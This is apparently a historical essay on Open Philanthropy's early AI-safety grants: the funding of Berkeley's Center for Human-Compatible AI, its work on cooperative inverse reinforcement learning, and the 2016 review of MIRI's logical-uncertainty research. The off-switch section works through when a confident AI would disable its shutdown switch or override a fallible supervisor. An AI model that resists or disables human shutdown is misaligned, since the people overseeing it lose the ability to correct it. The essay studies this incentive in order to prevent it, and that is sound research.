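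In a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski urged scepticism about the standard assumptions behind work on AI risk, and twice as much about the extreme claims and policies that seemed to follow. Gray (2017) answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, on MIRI's website. Karnofsky's case is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, since transformative AI need not be superintelligent and people can misuse a machine that works perfectly. But Cegłowski's warning about extreme claims and policies still applies, because when the stakes are enormous, a small mistake in an assumption can change the conclusion a great deal, as in the calculations above.

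### The harm his own grants might do

Karnofsky thought a funder in this field could easily do harm. Drawing attention to the risks could encourage exaggerated press coverage, and he believed it already had. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article in the philanthropy press about the new priority, opens dramatically by paraphrasing the mathematician from *Jurassic Park*. The worst of what he feared did not happen in the next few years. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a guide for donors, records no truly terrible publicity that year, but still judges that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. The guide is one person's recollection of one year, but it shows that Karnofsky was not alone in his caution.

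He also feared that exaggeration and talk of regulation would turn AI researchers against the subject, and that funding research without their support would make it look unserious. Dewey's experience of finding common ground and the results of the 2015 programme are evidence against this. Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts over 40 academic publications by its grantees in a year and a half, and notes that the White House cited the institute's open letters in its reports on AI. The institute was describing its own success, but the publications and citations are easy to check. A different conflict developed between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms such as discrimination, who compete for money and attention. Karnofsky had concentrated on winning over machine-learning researchers and said little about the people worried about present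 harms.

Karnofsky could do least about the risk of an echo chamber among his advisers and the effective altruism community. Amodei advised on the forecast, sat on the 2015 programme's review panel and helped write the work that Karnofsky cited on tractability. Karnofsky made a real attempt to counter the risk by talking to 25 outsiders, and in 2019 he planned a team to document the funder's most debatable views and seek criticism of them from inside and outside. His circle does not seem to have made him alarmist, at least about when advanced AI would arrive, since later critics complained that the funder's forecasts were too late.

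It is harder to say whether the circle misled Karnofsky about accidents. He acknowledged that catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work would look like a waste. Ten years later, the Singapore AI Safety Institute reported that safety incidents affected millions of users, and researchers were still listing unsolved problems. This counts against the view that safety would take care of itself. He also argued against regulation in 2016 on the premise that existing systems posed few risks, which no longer holds. But these incidents are not global catastrophes, and they are weak evidence of how likely one is.

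## The founding grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Karnofsky's plan for 2016 included academic centres. In August Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the first of them, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put the funder's total giving on AI risk at around $7.5 million that September, so this grant was about three quarters of the total. It was eleven times the size of that month's grant to MIRI.

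### Terms and budget

Open Philanthropy named seven professors who would work with Russell. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were computer scientists at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths was a psychologist there. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern taught computer science at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja taught it at the University of Michigan. All seven already had posts, so the money would mainly go to students and postdocs.

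The centre's possible research topics ranged from engineering to philosophy. It might study how a machine could infer human values from text and video, or how to write goals using words such as "health" and "death", which have no sharp definition. It might also study how to allow for people's inconsistency, and how a machine should weigh one person's interests against another's.

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, which would cover more than half of the first year's budget but only about 16% of the later annual budget. For his own research and his students, Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the defence agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation.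 Most of this was already committed or soon would be.

He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for a decision because it did not expect one until some months after January 2017 and thought the competition was very strong.

### Why a university centre

Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about the subject, and thought some might make a career of it. Those already committed could spend more time on it and do better work. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help to establish safety as a normal part of machine learning, which mattered to Open Philanthropy because it worried about making the subject look unserious. The length of the commitment was part of the attraction, since an American doctorate takes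 about five years and a professor recruiting a student needs to know that the money will last.

Staff were also studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and their impression so far was that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. This evidence has the same weakness as Karnofsky's list of philanthropic successes, since failed efforts may have funded new centres just as often. Open Philanthropy called the study unfinished, and the direct arguments about students and time are stronger.

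Much of the case for the grant rested on Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it thought him a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. He therefore provided the support Karnofsky had found MIRI lacking in 2012, from someone whose standing did not depend on the cause. However, the grant also depended heavily on one professor's judgement about which research was worth doing.

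### Learning what people want by watching them

In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which became the starting point for much of the centre's research. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by having the system observe someone's behaviour, assume that the behaviour is a good way of getting what that person wants, and work out which rewards would explain it. Russell developed algorithms for this in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later became a sceptic about AI risk.

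Inverse reinforcement learning looks like a solution to the value alignment problem because nobody has to write the goal down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) identified two flaws in it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student, published the paper with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell in June, two months before the grant.

The first flaw in inverse reinforcement learning is that a robot that copies a person's fondness for coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get some for the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but someone who makes coffee that way is a poor teacher. A good teacher explains the steps, shows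 where the spare beans are and lets the learner try.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a game between a person and a robot. Both know which preferences the person might have and how likely each is, but only the person knows the true ones. At each step both act, see what the other did, and receive the same score, which is based on the person's preferences. Even without rules about learning or teaching, the robot gains by learning the preferences and the person gains by teaching them.

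One of their examples concerns office supplies. Suppose a woman values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She makes two items while the robot observes, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the best choice for her own turn, they are worth 1.02. The robot learns only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. A system that treats every demonstration as the person's best effort makes an assumption that a sensible user has good reason to violate.

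They also ran a simulation in which a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable from a demonstrator's path through it. A demonstrator who did the task well went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. A demonstrator who chose a path in order to teach visited several good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, teaching worked better than expert performance on every measure. But the demonstrator was also a program, so the result confirms the mathematics and is not evidence of how people behave.

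The theory was also far from practical use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is far easier to solve than a general game of this kind but still very hard. The proof assumes that the person and the robot can agree on a strategy in advance, which the researchers admitted is infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported solving larger games, including a cooking task in which the robot had to work out which recipe the person was making, but described the work as still far from achieving value alignment in the real world.

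### The off-switch game

That November the same four researchers applied the framework to whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The system in Karnofsky's example similarly keeps engineers away from its reward sensor. In 2015 researchers at MIRI had tried to alter a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but managed only to make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

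In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot has a different kind of goal. It tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

As an invented example, suppose the robot believes an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and that the person knows which value is correct.

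| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (60%) | If the action is worth −20 (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person will press it only when the action is bad, and the robot would then want to stop too. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 compared with acting at once, and adds an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6 compared with giving up. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller number, 6, because it is the advantage of waiting over the better alternative.

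Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the person is rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot free information about its own objective, and free information can't hurt someone who uses it well. A bolt of lightning would also stop the robot, but unlike the switch, it would give the robot no information about whether the action was a good idea.

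### When the person makes mistakes

The proof assumes that the person always uses the switch correctly. If, in the example above, she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* whether the action would turn out well or badly, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*. Waiting is better than giving up as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time, so a robot that is very unsure about its action can still do better by waiting for a very unreliable supervisor.

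The result changes if the robot is confident. Suppose it now gives the action a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. If the person is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time, the robot does better by disabling the switch. A robot that is completely certain will override her if she makes any mistakes at all.

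Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it has to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it properly. They used a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of the action is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

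σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's competence. The second is the loss from having someone interfere with a plan that looked good.

This makes it difficult to use the result against accident risk. The systems that worried Open Philanthropy would be far more capable than the people supervising them, and an adult might look to such a system much like the toddler in the car. If the system is right, people lose nothing when it ignores them, but if it is confident and mistaken, it will disable the switch exactly when they need it. The guarantee also weakens as the robot learns, because its incentive to wait shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty disappears.

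Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and that extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also pointed out that the switch was the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

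Later work kept the basic result and narrowed it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examined a robot that can't be sure the person is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved again that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and even that may not be enough. Both papers use small models of a single decision, but designers can learn from them that a system that ignores its uncertainty about what people want has a reason to resist them.

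*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges support from both the centre and Open Philanthropy, and it is close to the kind of work the funder had hoped to support. It turned a vague worry into a formal problem that other researchers could prove results about and criticise. It did not offer, or claim to offer, a method for building a machine that accepts correction.

### The recorded forecast

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, staff recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that one or more of the technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Russell had said that a fully funded centre might spend that much in its first year. The grant would supply only $1.1 million a year, so Russell would have to raise the rest.

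The forecast's outcome doesn't appear to be public, since staff keep the scores in an internal database. Indirect evidence suggests it came true, or nearly did. Outside estimates put the centre's 2019 budget at around $3 million, though that is a budget for the year after the deadline, not a record of spending in 2018. The reputation test was easy to pass, as it needed only one favourable adviser. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, later co-wrote several papers that the centre lists among its publications. That suggests he thought well of the centre, though as a collaborator he was not an independent judge.

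The result of this forecast could not show whether staff were good or bad at predicting, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens. The forecast also covered only the centre's size and standing. Open Philanthropy recorded no forecast about whether the research would make any AI system safer, though such a forecast would have been much harder to score.

### The centre since 2016

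Open Philanthropy later increased its support for the centre. In November 2019 it added $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*). Two years later it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than double the original rate. The larger sum was meant to expand research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

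| Grant | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| Supplement, November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years |
| Renewal, 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years |

The funder also pays for interns at the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate charity. Good Ventures lists one such grant at $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a third-party copy of the grant database, lists what seems to be the same grant at $1,050,000 after an update in May 2025.

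Four years after its launch, CHAI (2020) counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdocs. Since then, its clearest product has been the people it trained. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) lists six students who finished doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, although it describes one of them as a postdoc. Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT, Rohin Shah joined DeepMind's team working on the safety of general AI, and another graduate went to Cruise, a self-driving car company. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) adds four more for the following year, including Adam Gleave, who went to FAR.ai, a new AI safety research company, and one who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

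This is what a field-building grant was supposed to produce, but some of these people would surely have worked on safety anyway, since a student who applies to a centre with this name is probably already interested. The centre's clearer contribution was to give them supervisors, salaries and colleagues at a time when few universities offered any of these for the subject.

Russell reported 54 papers for the 18 months to the end of 2021 and 32 for the year to April 2023. These counts are harder to use because the publication lists include work by affiliates at other universities, to which the centre may have contributed little.

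In a result from those years that drew wide attention, researchers at the centre and elsewhere trained a program to look for weaknesses in Go systems that play better than any human. The program beat these systems with a strategy so silly that, according to Russell, no human player would fall for it. A system can therefore be superhuman in ordinary play and still fail badly in situations its training never covered, a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called distributional shift.

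The centre's larger aim was to change how people build AI. Russell wanted machines to try to bring about what people prefer, rather than pursue a fixed objective. They would remain uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. He presented the idea to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, and included it in a new edition of his textbook. The researchers now call the cooperative games "assistance games". They sent most of their papers to the leading machine-learning conferences so that the idea would spread beyond a small safety community.

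By the centre's own account, the change had not gone far. In 2022 Russell wrote that work on making the new model practical and safe was only in its first phase. A year later he observed that nobody designs large language models in the traditional sense, and that they work on unknown principles. Companies train these models on people's judgements of their answers, a method related to learning preferences from behaviour. But the companies arrived at this method in a different way, and the models lack the guarantees Russell wanted.

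His influence on policy is easier to see, though most of the evidence again comes from him. According to the 2023 report, he played a decisive part in getting the European Union's AI Act to treat recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, as high-risk. The report also lists meetings with ministers, members of Congress and officials in about ten countries. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had doubted that it knew how to fund useful policy work, but a technical grant seems to have led to some.

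Less is on record about the past three years. As of 2026, the menu on CHAI's website lists only one annual report, which covers the period up to May 2023. The five-year renewal from 2021 also ends around 2026.

### Whether it would have existed anyway

The best evidence that the centre depended on the grant is Open Philanthropy's own statement that Russell would not plan to announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money. Even if he had spent his whole allowance from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA in one year, along with a tenth of the Leverhulme money, he would have had about $770,000, roughly half of the smallest budget he thought a centre needed. Most of the $770,000 was already committed, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to offer a substantial sum soon.

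The timing also supports this. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times before, but concrete talks about a centre began only after it had made AI risk a priority for the year. This account comes from Open Philanthropy, and Berkeley staff checked it before publication, so it is not neutral about whether the grant was needed, but nothing in the record contradicts it.

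The research had started before the grant. Russell had been working on inverse reinforcement learning for 18 years, and he, Abbeel, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell had already published the cooperative version. In Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Russell pointed to earlier support from the Future of Life Institute and said that the work was "already leading to some surprising new ideas". Without the centre, the four would probably still have gone on to something like the off-switch game, but they would have lacked the money for a few dozen students and postdocs.

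The centre's later income gives little support to the idea that someone else might have paid for a centre later, though the National Science Foundation could have approved Russell's application and private interest in AI safety grew after 2016. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, against nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the three donors' total. That figure may overstate how much the centre depended on Open Philanthropy, because other donors may have held back when they saw a much richer one already paying. Still, no other donor on that list gave enough in the centre's first six years to replace the founding grant.

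## The 2016 review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy could base the Berkeley grant largely on Russell's reputation. Nobody at MIRI had similar standing in academic computer science, and MIRI's work belonged to no established subfield, so Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate the research directly. In its write-up of the August 2016 grant to MIRI, it said it was going into some detail because donors also found MIRI hard to assess and would want a frank opinion.

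### A question about pi

Agent Foundations was MIRI's mathematical programme on how an ideally reliable reasoning agent should work. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* listed three challenges: designing a system that reliably pursues whatever objectives it has, making it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and giving it the right objectives. The first challenge had the most questions that people could already work on. MIRI called this area "highly reliable agent design", and all five results under review belonged to it. One was about how a system can reason about programs like itself, and the other four were about logical uncertainty.

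Logical uncertainty is the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that one cannot yet prove or refute. For example, nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would say the probability that it is a 7 is one in ten. Standard probability theory forbids this answer because it requires the consequences of a claim to be at least as probable as the claim itself. The definition of pi determines every digit, so anyone who is certain of the definition must give the correct digit a probability of 1 and every other digit a probability of 0. The theory works well for ignorance of facts, such as how a die will land, but not when you have all the facts and lack only the time to do the calculation.

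Nate Soares, MIRI's director, explained why this mattered for AI in his response to the review, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He argued that any capable system will have to guess at results it lacks the resources to calculate, such as what another program will do, or what it will do itself. He saw choosing an action as the same kind of problem, because the system's objective and the facts about the world determine which action is best, but no machine has time to work it out. MIRI used formal logic because mathematicians already had good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7", though Soares didn't expect advanced AI to run on it. MIRI also ignored efficiency at first, asking what a system should do if it ran on a computer the size of Jupiter.

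### The four papers

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned programs that rewrite themselves. If a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, it must be able to trust the new version's proofs, because the new version will install successors too. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, which means that a program can't fully justify trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can justify trusting one that assumes a little less. Fallenstein and Kumar built a method based on this into HOL, a logic that computers use for checking proofs. Their method relies on assumptions that enormous infinite sets exist. A program that assumes *n* + 1 such sets can trust the proofs of a program that assumes *n*, so one that starts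 with ten can approve ten generations of successors.

Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft about problems that take too much computation to solve exactly. He treated the answers as uncertain and tried to define the best estimate that a reasoner with limited computing time could give.

In *Inductive Coherence* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares looked for a way to assign probabilities to unsettled claims that would be consistent with logic. You may not know a distant digit of pi, but you know that it can't be both 3 and 5, so your probabilities for the ten possible digits shouldn't add up to more than 1. Their program takes a claim and a number *n*, and returns a probability that converges as *n* grows. The limit is 1 for claims that follow from the axioms and 0 for claims that contradict them. Before they reach their limits, the probabilities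 must also reflect certain logical links between claims, such as a long chain in which each claim implies the next.

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor studied learning from patterns. Someone who has seen a million digits of pi will expect 3 and 5 to appear equally often in later digits, although nobody has proved that they do. The difficulty is that harder calculations take longer, so the learner gets its feedback later and later. Their learner has to decide which of several forecasters to follow.

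Delayed feedback can badly mislead a learning algorithm. Suppose one coin toss settles a thousand predictions, and the algorithm sees the result only after making all of them. A forecaster who always says heads will be right every time or wrong every time. If the coin lands heads, a standard algorithm counts a thousand successes and follows that forecaster into the next batch, where a new toss settles ten thousand predictions and is as likely to come up tails. The best forecaster always says 50%, but the standard algorithm rarely favours that one. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm compares forecasters on questions spaced so far apart that each answer arrives before the next question, so it would count each toss once. They argued that it eventually predicts as well as the best possible forecaster, provided that this forecaster is among those it compares.

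### Logical induction

MIRI thought *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays mattered mainly as a pair. The simplest way of respecting logic had turned out to conflict with the simplest way of learning from patterns, and MIRI's newest result, logical induction, both respected logic and learned from patterns. Open Philanthropy's reviewers could judge that result only from a presentation. Garrabrant, Taylor, Soares and two colleagues published the full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), that September.

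The idea is based on a market in mathematical claims, where a share in "the millionth digit of pi is 7" pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false. The share's price is the market's probability for the claim. Each day a theorem prover publishes new proofs, and the market sets new prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), MIRI's shorter presentation of the result, defines a logical inductor as a computable way of setting these prices that no efficient trader can exploit. An efficient trader is a program whose running time doesn't grow too fast from day to day. It exploits the market if it can win without limit while risking only a limited sum.

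This requirement alone is enough to produce sensible probabilities. If the prices for the ten possible values of a digit added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and collect $1 when the prover worked out the digit. Repeating this for digit after digit would bring unlimited profit, so the total has to approach $1. Similarly, if the market kept charging 30 cents for "this digit is 7", a trader could sell one share for every digit and pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, gaining 20 cents a digit on average. The price therefore has to fall towards 10 cents, and it stays there until somebody can work out the digit, because no efficient trader knows a better price. Garrabrant and his colleagues had listed many properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, and they proved formal versions of ten of them from the trading requirement alone.

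They also proved that such prices exist by describing a program that finds them. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The program combines the possible traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices that leave the supertrader nothing to gain. Simulating ever more traders makes the program far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. A trader may win a lot before the prices improve, and the theorem gives no date by which any particular price will be reasonable.

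### How the review worked

Beckstead led the investigation. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. The funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, and older work might have involved Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of the judges. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays as one result. The funder left out the other result on his list, a paper on whether agents that learn to predict each other can all start out with some belief in what the others will actually do. Soares thought outsiders would like it better than any of the four papers and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good review.

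Two of the four technical advisers read each of the four papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, with two for each paper except *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which had one because suitable people were hard to find. Logical induction had no external review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard the presentation and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, much of it in conversation with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

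The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Beckstead told Soares in an email that the outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He didn't ask them about AI risk. The advisers were to say how far each result advanced MIRI's own agenda, and then how much AI risk would fall with more work of the same kind.

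### What the reviewers found

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers estimated that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce a comparable amount in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. Seven people wrote the four reviewed papers, so this is a poor result, although the papers were only part of their work. By its own count, MIRI had released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

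The remark about supervision fits the published reviews. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, covering every completed paper. One outside reviewer of the paper on delays listed a good deal of earlier research on learning from late feedback, some of which Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had missed or described wrongly. The same reviewer found a gap in the main proof, where they had treated a random quantity as fixed, but suspected they could repair it. A good doctoral supervisor would probably have caught both problems.

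Another outside reviewer doubted that *Inductive Coherence* would help anyone make a decision. Under its method, the probability for a claim eventually settles, but someone who has to stop early can't tell how far the current figure is from the final one. The program's running time was also doubly exponential, so an input of 10 can take 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or about 10³⁰⁸, steps. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and reacted similarly: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer added that readers should take this with a huge grain of salt, and was enthusiastic about the general subject.

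*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was the clear exception. Its outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone toward formal analysis of systems with some level of self-understanding". The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried the method on a self-updating program. *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish because the paper was unfinished.

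The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious. They generally didn't believe that solving the problems of Agent Foundations would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought a solution would help if anyone could find one. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the period of Karnofsky's forecast. Christiano had thought about these questions longest of the four and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy said that his deeper understanding of value alignment might explain this, and described its own low opinion of the agenda's relevance as particularly tentative.

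One adviser's review of *Inductive Coherence* shows what the advisers preferred. The adviser argued that a system can be perfectly safe even if it misses a pattern, as long as it knows how unsure it is, and that a system can be dangerously overconfident now even if it will eventually be right. As an example of better research, the adviser cited a recent variant of Q-learning, a common way of training systems by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and the variant corrects this and performs better.

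### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead had asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers.

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Warm praise from one reviewer |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer impressed |
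| Paper on delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both reviewers critical |

He predicted the general tone correctly but was wrong about the best paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the paper on delays incorrect, but the reviewer found a gap in its proof. He then admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

MIRI had warned that, without far more discussion than they had time for, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well. If that is true, a poor review is weak evidence that the research was going badly. Suppose the chance of a good review is 20% when the progress is real (using Soares's figure for *Inductive Coherence*) and 5% when it isn't. A poor review then multiplies the odds of real progress by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Two poor reviews, if independent, would lower a 50% chance of real progress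 to about 41%.

A group whose research was going badly could make the same prediction, which weakens this defence. The funder needed evidence from people who had spent longer on the subject, and that evidence was mixed. Christiano was relatively favourable, as MIRI would expect of someone who understood the problem. Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours. MIRI later said that it had expected the advisers to discuss technical details with its researchers before judging the papers' importance. It also said that the weight the funder gave to the written reviews had surprised it, a reaction the funder had not expected.

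In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. It argued that the two papers the reviewers liked least must have been steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. Soares agreed in detail with much of the criticism, including the complaint that *Inductive Coherence* gave no natural examples of its advantages. But he rejected the objection about running time, arguing that a very slow program was progress because earlier theories of ideal reasoning described programs that no computer could run even with unlimited time. He also showed that the simple standard method one reviewer had recommended for late feedback fails on an example in the paper.

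Soares traced the disagreement about relevance to two beliefs. He thought that making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers supposed. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI arrives first. He therefore considered the repair to Q-learning good research, but thought ordinary machine-learning researchers would do it anyway and MIRI could contribute more by working on questions that suited nobody else.

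### Dewey's essay on highly reliable agent design

The funder had promised to write more about its reasons. Dewey (2017) gave his own in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, and warned that colleagues disagreed with parts of the essay and that some of it was very likely wrong. He had often left conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of its case, so he reconstructed one. In his version, people will at some point lose the ability to correct many plausible kinds of advanced AI. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning first.

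Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of it that made them confident in its goals. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply that description. MIRI was looking for a small set of principles that would completely define good reasoning, and he had found no case where such a theory had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2012. Two very accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, which is much less than MIRI was hoping for.

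He also noticed that few AI researchers supported the work. Poor communication might have explained this, since MIRI worked outside universities and didn't write like academics. But he thought misunderstanding was unlikely to explain the lack of interest, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and purposes accurately, and some had admired *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. He gave one example against his own argument. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied MIRI's work on decision theory, the theory of rational choice, thought highly of it, yet it had hardly any other supporters in philosophy.

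Because of these doubts, he thought there was only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming they had done little other safety research. He favoured an alternative, based partly on Christiano's ideas, of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when a situation is unfamiliar. A system wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes to predict that people would disapprove of being killed. He thought there was about a 75% chance that this kind of research was more promising, and cut his figure for MIRI's theory to around 10%. If the two judgements were independent, the figure would be 5% (20% × 25%), so he must have thought that MIRI's theory was more likely to be useful if the alternative fell short.

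Dewey still thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's view a very low probability of being right, such as 1%. MIRI's staff had seen the problem earlier than almost anyone, and hardly any other funder would support this research. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the theory mattered.

Soares, replying below the essay, compared the mistakes he feared to a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He didn't expect most flaws in an advanced system to be catastrophic, because the most likely result was a system that didn't work. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because every system that reasons about the real world has to handle it, not because it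 had a particular disaster in mind. Dewey found it hard to see which failures the theory would prevent, and asked for examples. The answer was that MIRI expected its results to help with many failures in a general way. Basic science often works like this, but it gives a funder little to check. Taylor had explained the motivation more concretely that winter, in an essay that MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* recommended. She separated the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning that develops inside its parts. AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched for moves and how they had trained it, but not how its networks judged a position.

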